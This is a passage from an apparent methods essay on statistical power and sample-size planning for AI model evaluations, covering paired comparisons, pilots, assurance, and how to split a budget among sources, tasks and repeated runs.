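Card and colleagues used their loop to examine the benchmarks of 2020, including GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that researchers used to rank models. For each test, they estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that the test could detect with 80% power, and compared this with the average improvement that papers claimed.

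MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. The smallest improvement its 1,725-item test set could detect was about 1.6 points, but the claimed improvements averaged 0.6. For SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell if a film review is positive, the smallest detectable improvement was about 1.0 point, and the claimed improvements also averaged 0.6. QQP had almost 391,000 items and could detect improvements as small as about 0.1 points, well below the average claim of 0.4. Card and colleagues suggested that researchers consider retiring MRPC and SST-2 for comparing models.

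Card and colleagues also collected published comparisons from 14 papers and estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. Most of those papers had reported no significance test on the test set. The 46% is rough, because they had to predict each improvement and each rate of agreement from the other papers' results. The GLUE scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the same arithmetic still applies. High scores make the problem worse, because when the best model already scores 97%, a new one can improve on it by at most 3 points.

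Simulation was more useful for evaluations in which people rate the quality of generated text. Texts vary in quality, and raters vary in how generous they are and which qualities they respond to. The program needed seven assumed values to describe this variation, and treating all raters as identical could have made power look too high. The most common design at a major 2019 conference used 100 texts with three raters each. With variation typical of the datasets that Card and colleagues studied, this design lacked adequate power unless the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

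### Changing one element at a time

The table shows how the diagnosands of the two-model example change when evaluators alter part of the design. All values use the normal approximation. The false positive rate is for the case where each model alone solves 9% of the tasks.

| Design | Bias (points) | Power | False positive rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 200 independent tasks, paired analysis | 0 | 52% | 5% | 95% |
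| Same tasks, analysis ignores the pairing | 0 | 12% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 200 separate tasks for each model | 0 | 24% | 5% | 95% |
| 20 sources of ten, analysis allows for sources | 0 | 23% | 5% | 95% |
| 20 sources of ten, analysis ignores sources | 0 | 52% | 24% | 76% |
| 200 independent tasks that A fails, paired analysis | +24 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

The design in the last row almost always gives a significant result, but it would also do so if the two models were equally good, because B would still solve about a quarter of the tasks that A fails.

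Simulation can lead to a change in the analysis alone. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tested whether a language model's scores for research papers agreed with conference reviewers' decisions. The registered plan specified one type of bootstrap interval. A simulation showed that, at the planned sample size, this interval contained the true value too rarely, while another type reached its stated coverage. Georgantas therefore used the second type for most of the analysis and reported the change. Running the simulation before registering the plan would have avoided this deviation.

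Researchers can also use this method after a study. Blair, Coppock and Humphreys (2021), in *compare_designs*, propose declaring the original plan and the study as carried out as two designs, then comparing them formally. AI evaluations seldom go exactly to plan. An agent may crash on some tasks, or a developer may withdraw a model halfway through. Comparing the two designs would show whether the deviation matters for the conclusion.

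### Two analyses of one reading trial

Simulation can help researchers decide between analyses of the same data, as it did in a dispute over a children's computer game. GraphoGame Rime teaches phonics, the links between letters and sounds. Worth, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *GraphoGame Rime*, evaluated it in a trial that randomly assigned 398 pupils in 15 English schools to either the game or usual teaching, which included extra help with reading. They found no evidence that the game improved reading more than usual teaching did.

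*An Evaluation of the Efficacy of GraphoGame Rime for Promoting English Phonics* (2020) reached the opposite conclusion from the same trial. Its authors, who had provided training and technical support for the game, pointed out that many children had not really been playing when logged in, and that some had played for as little as 133 minutes in a whole term. They therefore compared only the 95 children who had progressed beyond the average point in the game with all 196 children in the control group. On this comparison, the game looked better than the usual teaching.

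The second analysis has some logic, since a game can hardly teach a child who doesn't play it. Bishop and Hulme tested it in *When Alternative Analyses of the Same Data Come to Different Conclusions* (2024), using DeclareDesign to simulate trials in which they knew the game's true effect. The original analysis estimated the effect accurately. Selecting the more advanced players biased the estimate substantially upward, and using several outcome measures made the problem worse. Bishop and Hulme concluded that the game had no benefit over the usual teaching.

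The selection causes bias if children who read better also progress further in the game. Random assignment makes the two whole groups similar on average, but it doesn't make the top half of one group similar to the whole of the other. Suppose the game teaches nothing and progress in it correlates at 0.3 with final reading scores. If both are normally distributed, the top half of players will score about 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 standard deviations above their group's average, before any adjustment for earlier scores. The 2020 paper cites reviews that put the average effect of reading software between 0.14 and 0.19 standard deviations. So a fairly weak correlation could make a game that teaches nothing look more effective than the average reading program.

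Changing the inquiry to the effect on children who play enough, which is a reasonable estimand, doesn't fix the comparison. The right control group would then be the children who *would have* played enough if they had received the game, and nobody knows which of the 196 they are.

AI evaluators can make the same mistake if they give an agent a search tool in half of its runs and, from that half, keep only the runs in which it used the tool successfully. Those runs probably involve easier tasks, so the tool would look helpful even if it made no difference.

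### When a formula is enough

For a paired comparison on independent tasks, the sample-size formula gives an answer at once. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, writes the variance in terms of the two models' scores, a and b, and the correlation between them, r:

σ² = a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) − 2r√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

With scores of 60% and 66% and a correlation of 0.62, this gives the same 0.1764 as before, and so the same 385 tasks.

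Kotawala checked the formula by simulating five settings where it predicts 80% power, with 1,500 repetitions per setting. The standard paired test had a median power of 79%, and the largest deviation from 80% was about 5 points. Kotawala also took three pairs of real models from a public leaderboard, calculated how many questions each pair needed for 80% power, and drew that many at random from the real results 1,000 times. Power was between 80% and 83%, within about two Monte Carlo standard errors of the target.

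The larger danger is putting the wrong number into the formula. Suppose two models score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. Comparing them requires 1,028 tasks. The shortcut that Kotawala warns about takes a calculator's figure of 736 per model and multiplies it by 1 − r, which gives 515. The multiplication is correct, but it should start from about 1,470, the number of tasks each of two independent groups would need. The figure of 736 is enough only for comparing one model with a fixed, known score. With 515 tasks, the power would be about 51%, and evaluators who simulated the plan would see the shortfall.

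It is unclear how often people make this mistake. Kotawala attributes the figure of 736 to a standard textbook and two popular tools, including R's pwr package, but does not say how often the shortcut appears in published evaluations. The attribution to pwr looks doubtful, because its two-sample function uses a formula that gives 1,471. Readers can quickly check a calculator by entering 65% and 60% and seeing which figure it returns.

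The formula can also fail when the models get different results on very few tasks. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) tests a method for making AI agents more reliable on 60 tasks per benchmark, using an *exact test*. This test uses only the tasks on which the two versions get different results, and calculates how likely the split would be if a fair coin had decided each one. If all the changes are improvements, five are not enough for significance, because five tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time. Six are enough, at 3.1%. When the method truly fixes 5% of tasks and breaks none, six or more improvements appear in only 7.9% of evaluations, but the normal formula gives a power of about 43%. The sample sizes needed for 80% power are similar, at 157 tasks for the exact test and about 150 for the formula, so a check at that size alone would not reveal the problem.

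Evaluators sometimes calculate power after an evaluation by putting the observed difference into a power formula. Card and colleagues warn against this because the result adds no information beyond the p-value. For example, a result exactly at the 5% significance threshold always gives a power of about 50%. Kotawala also uses observed differences, but to calculate how many questions a benchmark would need to detect a difference of that size with 80% power. On a benchmark of 10,042 questions, two models differed by 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049 on one test and 0.054 on another. The benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect that difference with 80% power.

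Kotawala applied this check to the ten leading models on the leaderboard's version of MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. If the questions were treated as independent, the benchmark was too small to resolve four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models. Allowing for correlation within subjects raised this to six. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. The intraclass correlation of the differences within subjects was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject it produced a design effect of 31.5 and raised the number of questions needed to 13,621. The result also depended on how the questions were grouped. Splitting each subject in two left five gaps unresolved, and grouping the questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved.

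## Where do the values in the simulated world come from?

The power figures for models A and B rest on invented numbers: A solves 60% of the tasks, B solves 66%, and they get different results on 18%. Evaluators planning a real comparison have to replace these with values that they have some reason to believe. They need to know or assume:

- each model's success rate, and how much it varies from task to task
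- the correlation between the models' results on the same tasks
- the correlation between tasks that share a source
- the noise between runs of one model on one task
- the size of the difference between the models.

With the original values, the comparison needs 385 tasks for 80% power. The table shows the results of the same formulas with one value changed at a time.

| Assumption | Original value | New value | Tasks needed |
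|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates of A and B | 60% and 66% | 80% and 86% | 236 |
| Correlation between the models | 0.62 | 0.3 | 709 |
| Correlation within sources of ten tasks | 0 | 0.2 | 1,077 |
| True difference | 6 points | 3 points | about 1,560 |

The table has no value for noise between runs because each model attempts each task only once. That noise is included in the 18% disagreement. A plan with repeated runs needs a separate value for it.

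### Running a pilot

A *pilot* is a small data collection before the main one. Suppose A and B both attempt 100 pilot tasks. If they truly disagree on 18% of tasks, the pilot's estimate of that share has a standard error of 3.8 points, so most pilot estimates will fall between about 10.5% and 25.5%. To detect a 6-point difference, we would plan for about 220 tasks using the lower estimate and about 550 using the higher one.

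Evaluators can guard against a low pilot estimate by planning with a higher value. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation study of medical trials, examines this approach for the standard deviation. It inflates the pilot estimate to aim for an 80% chance of at least 90% power. As a result, about 80% of the planned trials are larger than they need to be, by up to 50% when the pilot is small. For A and B, a similar margin would raise the assumed disagreement from 18% to about 21%, and the planned number of tasks from 385 to about 455.

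The correlation within sources is much harder to estimate, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of sources in the pilot. Eldridge, Costelloe and colleagues (2016), in *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?*, studied the same problem in trials that randomise whole clusters of people. They simulated pilots, used each one to plan a main trial, and compared the planned size with the correct one. Unless the pilot had many clusters and many participants, the planned trials tended to be too small and varied widely in size. They concluded that pilots will usually be too small to estimate the intraclass correlation precisely enough.

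*Is a pilot study useful*, a conference talk by the same team (Kerry, Eldridge and colleagues), gives an example. A trial needs 480 people if it randomises them individually. If it randomises clusters of 50 people instead, and the intraclass correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 and the trial needs 34 clusters. Half of all pilots with five clusters lead to a plan for 27 clusters or fewer, a tenth to 10 or fewer, and another tenth to 59 or more. If 34 clusters give 80% power, 10 clusters give about 33%.

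The plans are more often too small than too large because the estimated correlation depends on how much the cluster averages vary, and five averages usually vary less than those of the whole population of clusters, though occasionally far more. A pilot with 50 bugs from each of five code repositories would therefore give little information about ρ, despite its 250 tasks. Kerry and colleagues recommend combining the pilot with findings from earlier studies, for example that patient outcomes in primary care usually have an intraclass correlation below 0.05.

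### Using earlier results on the same benchmark

AI evaluators can often get these values more easily than medical researchers can, because many benchmarks publish task-by-task results for dozens of models. One is SWE-bench, which tests coding agents on fixing real bugs in public repositories. Evaluators can use such results to calculate the intraclass correlation across all the repositories in the benchmark and the disagreement between any two models. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), the results of a handful of earlier submissions are enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one. A later section describes how well that prediction held on data the planners had not used.

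Estimating how often two models disagree requires a table of their results with a row for each task, because the same overall scores are compatible with very different rates of disagreement. If model A scores 60% and model B scores 66%, they could disagree on anywhere from 6% to 74% of the tasks, and the number of tasks needed for 80% power could be anywhere from 123 to about 1,600.

Old results can also mislead. Two versions of one developer's model probably fail on more of the same tasks than two unrelated models do, so evaluators should look at pairs of models similar to the ones they plan to compare. A new model may be much better than any in the table, in which case both the success rates and the disagreement between models will have changed. A new benchmark has no earlier results, so its designers need to run a pilot or use results from a similar older benchmark.

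### Resampling real results

If evaluators have a table of real results, the program can draw simulated data from it. The program treats the table as the whole population of tasks and picks rows at random, with replacement, until it has the planned number. If tasks share sources, it picks whole sources instead of individual rows. Each row contains both models' real results, so the simulated data keep the real correlation between the models, and evaluators don't need to write a formula for it.

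The evaluators know the true difference in this population, but they may want to plan for a different one. They can change it, but simply turning some of A's real failures into successes overstates the power. Suppose they create an improved model by doing this to 15% of the failures. The new model scores 66%, as intended, but it never fails a task that A solves, so the two disagree on only 6% of tasks. The simulated power with 200 tasks is then about 95%, when the realistic figure was 52%.

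A better method starts with the results of two real models, A and B, and changes only which one solves each task on which they disagree. If they disagree on 18% of tasks and the program makes B the solver of each with probability 2/3, then on average B alone solves 12% of tasks and A alone solves 6%, a difference of 6 points. With probability 1/2, the models are equally good, as a check of the false positive rate requires. When tasks share sources, choosing separately for each task would erase the correlation within each source. To simulate equally good models in that case, the program can toss one coin per source and, if it lands heads, swap the two models' results on all of that source's tasks.

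Repeated runs can come from real data too. Ye used a public collection with 10,000 stored answers per problem, from older open models such as Llama 3 and Pythia, on two sets of mathematics problems. Ye treated the share of correct answers among the 10,000 as a problem's true success rate, and drew 32, 128 or 512 of the stored answers for each simulated evaluation. As Ye points out, drawing answers independently removes any dependence between runs on the same problem, so this method can't test whether real runs are independent. Most tables are also far smaller than this collection. If a table has only one run per task, evaluators can't tell whether a model failed a task by chance or because it can't do the task.

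### Describing how hard the tasks are

Evaluators without a suitable table need a formula for how success rates vary across tasks. The usual choice is the *beta distribution*, which covers numbers between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The program draws a success probability p for each task from this distribution, then independently marks each run of the task as a success with probability p. The number of successes on a task then has a *beta-binomial* distribution.

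The mean of the beta distribution is α/(α + β), and the sum α + β controls the spread. The blog post *Simulating LLM Answers to Evaluation Datasets* uses α = 7 and β = 3 as an example, which gives an average success rate of 70%, with most tasks fairly close to it. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, the average is still 70%, but most tasks have a success rate near 0 or near 1. The intraclass correlation between runs on the same task is 1/(α + β + 1), so it is 0.09 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

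If a simulation draws every task's success probability from a beta distribution, the model can solve any task with enough attempts, because the distribution never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Real models cannot do some tasks at all, and this matters a great deal when the score is the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds. So researchers add a group of tasks with a success probability of 0, and another with a probability of 1 for tasks that the model never gets wrong.

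Ye fitted such a mixture to the stored answers, which cover 1,022 combinations of a problem and a model:

- 3.23% have a success probability of 0
- 2.05% have a success probability of 1
- 94.72% follow a beta distribution with α = 0.282 and β = 0.401.

The mean of the beta part is 0.282/0.683, or 41%, and the two lumps hardly change it. Both parameters are below 1, so the distribution is U-shaped. About 37% of the combinations have a success rate below 10%, and about 20% have one above 90%. The lumps are small because the beta part already puts so much weight near 0 and 1. The intraclass correlation between runs is about 0.62 over the whole mixture.

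These values are unsuitable for planning an evaluation of a current model. The 1,022 combinations pool weak and strong models, so part of the spread comes from differences between models rather than problems. Under the mixture, five runs on a problem would also all agree about 62% of the time, while Zhou and colleagues found about 80% for newer models on programming problems.

A short pilot can't determine the size of the lumps either. Under Ye's mixture, about 39% of the combinations would fail all five runs, but only one in twelve of those has a success rate of exactly zero, and the rest would eventually succeed. Ye concludes that, in general, a limited number of runs gives a useful lower bound on the share of problems a model can ever solve, but hardly any upper bound. It is therefore sensible to run the simulation with several mixtures. Ye's simulations used the fitted mixture and four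 invented ones, including one in which half of the problems are impossible for the model.

None of this gives the correlation between models. The blog post's recipe draws a new probability for every combination of model and question, so a question that is hard for one model is no more likely to be hard for another. If evaluators planned the comparison of A and B this way, the simulated correlation would be zero, and they would think they needed about 1,010 tasks instead of 385.

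*Item response theory*, which the post also describes, offers a way to build in shared difficulty. Its simplest version, the *Rasch model*, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and sets

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is higher by 1 succeeds 73% of the time. Because a task has the same difficulty b for every model, hard tasks are hard for all of them. But the Rasch model makes models too alike in which tasks they find hard. If B has higher ability than A, it has a better chance on every task, so A isn't really better at any of them.

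### Choosing the difference to plan for

The size of the difference is partly a choice. Sim (2019) explains in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* that researchers have to calculate the standard deviation but specify the difference. A pilot gives some idea of the difference that the main study may find, but researchers have to decide which differences are worth finding.

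Many researchers nevertheless plan on the difference they see in their pilot. With 100 tasks, the estimated difference between A and B has a standard error of 4.2 points, so about one pilot in six will show a difference of 10 points or more when the true difference is 6. Evaluators who plan for a 10-point difference will use about 138 tasks, and their real power will be 39% instead of 80%. Another sixth of pilots will show 2 points or less, suggesting that about 3,500 tasks or more are needed. Many teams would then give up, so the evaluations that go ahead are disproportionately those whose pilots overestimated the difference.

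Sim warns about this selection in medicine and reports simulations of it. The simulated researchers went ahead with a trial if the pilot's effect was larger than 0.25 standard deviations. They went ahead after 19% of pilots when the treatment had no effect, and after 43% when the true effect was 0.20, which they would still consider too small to matter.

Taking the effect from a published study carries a similar risk, since small studies are often published only if they find a large effect. In an example from *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science*, the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, but an earlier small study reported 1.34. A new study designed to have 80% power to detect the reported effect would have 19% power to detect the true one. Sometimes researchers have little alternative. The pilot for *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026),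 an experiment on how persuasive language models are, had fewer than ten people per group, so the researchers took the effect from an earlier study. They aimed for 95% power, which required about 731 participants and leaves some margin in case the earlier study exaggerated the effect. Other researchers have asked language models to guess the effect, which a later section examines.

Pan and Pan (2026) published their pilot projections next to the later results in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, which studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. They changed one intermediate value in an arithmetic problem and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Some evaluations of this kind count only problems that the model originally got right. Pan and Pan measured how many points this adds to the score,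 compared with counting every problem.

| Model | Gap in pilot of 100 | Projected need for 80% power | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.8 points | about 400 problems | 7.4 points (1,000 problems) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.8 points | about 1,800 problems | 6.0 points (300 problems) |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.6 points | over 5,000 problems | no larger run |

Judging by the precision of the larger run, the GLM-5.3 projection of 400 problems would have been enough, since detecting a 7.4-point gap takes about 350. This was partly luck, because the pilot's 95% interval ran from −1.5 to 19.1 points. By the normal formula, a 19.1-point gap needs only about 60 problems and a 1-point gap needs over 21,000, and the pilot was compatible with both. The projection also seems to have allowed for more noise than there was, because the same formula applied to the pilot's estimate and interval gives about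 280 problems. This larger allowance compensated for the pilot's slightly high estimate of the gap.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the pilot estimated a smaller gap than the later, larger run did. The later result was barely significant (p = 0.046), and a run of 300 problems reaches significance only if the estimated gap is above roughly 5.8 points. If the true gap is 3.8 points, such a run has about 25% power, and every significant result overstates the gap. It is therefore unclear whether the pilot's estimate was too low or the larger run's was too high.

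Evaluators can avoid these problems by planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision, which Sim calls the *minimum important difference*. Suppose B costs more than A and a company would switch only for an improvement of at least 5 points. If the models disagree on 18% of tasks, the company needs about 557 tasks for 80% power. The 18% still comes from the pilot. The evaluation will probably miss a true improvement of 2 points, but the company wouldn't switch for an improvement that small.

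Somebody has to choose the minimum important difference, and a team with a fixed budget will be tempted to pick whichever difference its budget lets it detect. The choice is harder still for public leaderboards, because their readers make many different decisions. For a test that informs one particular decision, such as whether to release a model, I think the minimum important difference is clearly the better basis for a plan.

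### Averaging over plausible differences

*Assurance* is the average power over all the differences that the evaluators consider plausible, weighted by how plausible each one is. It comes from medical statistics, where, according to *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025), Spiegelhalter and colleagues introduced the idea and O'Hagan and colleagues named it. For a design with n tasks,

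assurance(n) = Σ (weight of δ) × (power with n tasks if the true difference is δ)

Suppose the evaluators plan to use 385 tasks and consider differences of 2, 6 and 10 points equally likely. The power is about 15% for 2 points, 80% for 6 and nearly 100% for 10, so the assurance is about 65%. Raising the assurance to 80% would take about 1,290 tasks, and even then the power for a 2-point difference would be only about 40%.

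A simulation can calculate assurance with a small change. Each repetition first draws a difference and then builds its world from it:

```r
gap    <- sample(c(0.02, 0.06, 0.10), 1)
shares <- c(both = 0.54, only_A = (0.18 - gap) / 2,
            only_B = (0.18 + gap) / 2, neither = 0.28)
```

The share of significant results over all repetitions is then the assurance.

The answer depends heavily on the weights. *A review of Bayesian perspectives on sample size derivation for confirmatory trials* (2020) calculates the sample size for a closely related average that includes only effects large enough to matter. Reaching 80% takes 854, 126 or 32 participants under three sets of weights. The smallest number is for planners who are confident of a large effect, so assurance gives little protection against optimism. *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance* (2023)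 explains that assurance can also have a ceiling. If the evaluators see a one-in-four chance that the models are equally good, the assurance can't exceed about 76% however many tasks they use.

The hybrid method in that paper removes the ceiling. Planners fix the difference at the smallest one that matters and average the power only over the other uncertain values. For A and B, they could fix the difference at 6 points and give equal weight to disagreement shares of 10.5%, 18% and 25.5%, roughly the range that a pilot of 100 tasks leaves open. With 385 tasks, the average power is about 80%, but the power at each share is 96%, 80% and 65%, respectively. Evaluators who want 80% power even at the largest share need about 550 tasks.

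## How should a budget be divided among sources, tasks and repeated runs?

Comparing models A and B with 80% power requires 385 tasks if each model attempts each task once. Writing and checking that many tasks can be expensive, while running a model again on an existing task is often cheap. Evaluators may therefore want to write fewer tasks and run each one several times. How well this works depends on where the uncertainty in the score comes from.

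### Variance between tasks and within them

Suppose a model runs R times on each of N tasks, and each task has its own success probability, p. The *between-task variance*, V_b, is the variance of p across the task population. The *within-task variance*, V_w, is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much a single run's result varies around p.

Averaging R independent runs of one task divides the variation around p by R but leaves p itself unchanged. The task's average result therefore has a variance of V_b + V_w/R, and averaging N independent tasks divides this by N:

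variance of the score = (V_b + V_w/R) / N

Adding tasks reduces both parts of the variance, V_b/N and V_w/(NR), whereas adding runs reduces only the second. For the fixed-benchmark target, the tasks never change, so V_b drops out and the variance is V_w/(NR).

In the earlier example, the model solves 20% of the tasks half the time and always gets the same result on the rest, so V_w is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The total variance of a single result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so V_b is the remaining 0.16. With 100 tasks and one run each, the standard error for the task population is 4.6 points. Five runs per task reduce it only to 4.1 points, but running 500 different tasks once each reduces it to 2.0. For the fixed benchmark, five runs per task reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.0.

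Even unlimited runs can't bring the variance for the task population below V_b/N. With one run per task it is (V_b + V_w)/N, so repetition can divide it by at most

ceiling = 1 + V_w / V_b

The ceiling is 1.31 in the example. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow it by 1 − 1/√1.31, or about 13%.

### Choosing the number of runs by cost

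Let c_t be the cost of a task and c_r the cost of a run. A budget of C then pays for C/(c_t + R × c_r) tasks. Putting this number into the variance formula gives

variance = (V_b × c_t + V_w × c_r + V_b × c_r × R + V_w × c_t / R) / C

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on R. The first of them grows with R and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

best R = √((V_w × c_t) / (V_b × c_r))

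If a new task costs $500, a run costs $5, and the variances are those of the example, the formula gives 5.6 runs per task. A budget of $50,000 pays for 99 tasks with one run each (a standard error of 4.6 points), 94 tasks with six runs each (4.2 points) or 83 tasks with 20 runs each (4.4 points), so the choice matters little here. If new tasks cost nothing, the formula gives zero, and the best plan is to run as many tasks as possible, once each.

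The same reasoning applies when tasks share sources. Suppose the tasks come from code repositories, with the intraclass correlation of 0.3 from the earlier example. The between-task variance of 0.16 then consists of 0.063 between repositories and 0.097 between tasks within a repository. With S repositories, m tasks from each and R runs per task,

variance of the score = 0.063/S + 0.097/(S × m) + 0.05/(S × m × R)

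All the designs in this table use 500 runs.

| Repositories | Tasks from each | Runs per task | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

With 20 repositories, the standard error can't fall below 5.6 points, however many tasks and runs the evaluators add. New repositories are therefore the best purchase unless they cost much more than new tasks. If a repository costs ten times as much as one task with its single run, the cost formula gives √(0.147 × 10 / 0.063), or about five tasks per repository. (The 0.147 is the variance of single results within a repository, 0.097 + 0.05.)

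The budget can also go towards testing more prompt wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a fixed number of model calls among questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the paper recommends using all the available questions before adding prompt wordings. With one prompt and one run per question, the error can't fall any further once the questions run out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives a similar limit for benchmarks that use LLM judges. If a judge favours particular models, adding tasks won't reduce the resulting error, but adding judges will.

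### The ceiling on LeetCode problems

Zhou and colleagues measured these variances in their study of 16 models on 99 LeetCode problems. They ran each model five times on every problem with each of two prompts, one detailed and one minimal, and LeetCode's own judge marked the resulting 15,840 programs. Their summary figures leave out two models whose settings differed from the rest.

With the detailed prompt, the median ceiling was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by about 14%. The ceiling ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, whose interval could narrow by about 23%. Changing the prompt moved a model's ceiling by at most 0.16. The ceilings are low because a model usually passed all five runs of a problem or failed all five, so another run could change the result for only a few problems.

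The design effect explains why pooling a model's runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems. The median intraclass correlation between runs was 0.744, so the predicted factor by which the intervals were too narrow was √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99, and the measured median was 2.05. When Zhou and colleagues simulated datasets resembling three of the models, the pooled 95% interval contained the score for the problem population in only 60% to 72% of the datasets. Resampling whole problems, and then runs within each problem, gave coverage of about 95%.

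With the wider intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard could not be distinguished at the 95% level. The data are not enough to tell which of the top three models is best.

In their cost calculations, Zhou and colleagues use a V_w to V_b ratio of 0.28. With that ratio, the optimal number of runs per problem rises above one when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. But runs come in whole numbers, so under the same formula two runs per problem beat one only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run. The study's five runs would be optimal if a problem cost 88 times as much as a run. If problems cost ten times that amount, using five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than it would be with the optimal number. If they cost a tenth of that amount, the interval would be 9% wider.

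Precision is therefore a weak reason to repeat runs on this benchmark. A better reason is that evaluators can't separate V_b from V_w with a single run per problem, so Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three, though it gives only a rough answer. When they estimated the ceiling from two runs on half the problems, it differed from the ceiling on the other half by about 0.26 on average, which is large when a typical ceiling is only 0.34 above 1.

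The 14% applies to one benchmark at a *temperature* of 0.3, a fairly low setting for how random a model's answers are. A higher temperature, or more problems of medium difficulty, would probably raise the ceiling. The calculation also assumes that repeated runs on a problem are independent, which Zhou and colleagues could only partly check.

### Why comparisons can gain more from repetition

Repeated runs look far more useful in a worked example by Miller. When two models answer the same 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

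Part of the difference comes from the assumed tasks. Miller assumes success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so many questions are of middling difficulty. V_b is then 1/12 and V_w is 1/6, which puts the ceiling for a single model's score at 3.

The rest comes from pairing, which cancels the questions' shared difficulty but not the randomness in the two models' separate answers. Suppose both models have the same V_b and V_w, and let r be the correlation between their success probabilities across tasks. The difference then has a between-task variance of 2V_b(1 − r) and a within-task variance of 2V_w, so

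ceiling for a difference = 1 + V_w / (V_b × (1 − r))

With r = 0.5, Miller's assumptions give a ceiling of 5. The LeetCode median of 1.34 for one model would rise to about 1.7 in a comparison with r = 0.5, and to 2.7 with r = 0.8. At 2.7, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 39%, so repeated runs may greatly improve comparisons even when the ceilings for single scores are low.

Miller uses 1/9 for the between-task variance of the difference, but with a correlation of 0.5 it should be 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12. The corrected minimum detectable effects are about 12.9 and 6.8 points, so repetition helps slightly more than Miller reports. The correction also reduces the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference from the 969 mentioned earlier to about 727.

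*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings and found that noise between runs usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions when models answer the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the standard error from runs, so averaging enough runs could cut the variance by a factor of more than 5. For two versions of a model that began training from the same starting point, the standard error from the choice of tasks on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of the one from runs. Averaging 36 runs would therefore let evaluators detect differences about a quarter as large as they could with a single run.

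On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced question noise and increased run noise, while the total stayed about the same. The low temperature in the LeetCode study may therefore partly explain its low ceiling.

Lowering the temperature can reduce V_w but raise V_b, so it is not a reliable substitute for repeated runs. In Miller's example, the success probabilities on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. This removes V_w but triples V_b, from 1/12 to 1/4. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, evaluators can instead record the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, which removes V_w without changing the model's behaviour or repeating any runs.

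Suppose half of the variance in the difference between models A and B comes from run noise. Running each task five times instead of once would reduce the number of tasks needed for 80% power from 385 to 231, but raise the number of runs per model from 385 to 1,155. This is worthwhile if tasks are expensive.

Averaging many runs can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly, and another has a 61% chance. Enough runs will show that the second is better. But if users ask each model the same question many times and take its most common answer, both models will get nearly every question right.

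### Repeating only some tasks

If the target is a fixed benchmark, evaluators can't add tasks, but they may not need to repeat all of them. In an example from *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, the plan is to run each of 880 coding tasks five times, but the budget covers only 1,100 runs. Running each task once might give the right score, but the evaluators couldn't tell whether the other four runs would agree. The proposed method therefore runs every task once and repeats 220 randomly chosen tasks. If the repeats rarely disagree with the original runs, the evaluators can report a narrower interval.

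The paper tests this by drawing from recorded results for 16 model configurations. Compared with choosing 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random, the method gave narrower intervals for 15 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Doubling the number of repeats to 440 increased the reduction only to about 33%. When each planned run could include two attempts by an AI agent, the method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 comparisons.

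### Planning for rare failures

How evaluators divide a budget matters most when they are looking for rare failures, such as a model that occasionally helps with a dangerous request. If each independent run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, 500 runs will show at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. Raising that probability to 95% takes 2,995 runs.

Now suppose that the model can fail in only 1% of scenarios, and that it fails in 10% of its runs on those scenarios. The overall failure rate is still one in 1,000, but the chance of seeing a failure in 500 runs depends on how the evaluators divide the runs among scenarios.

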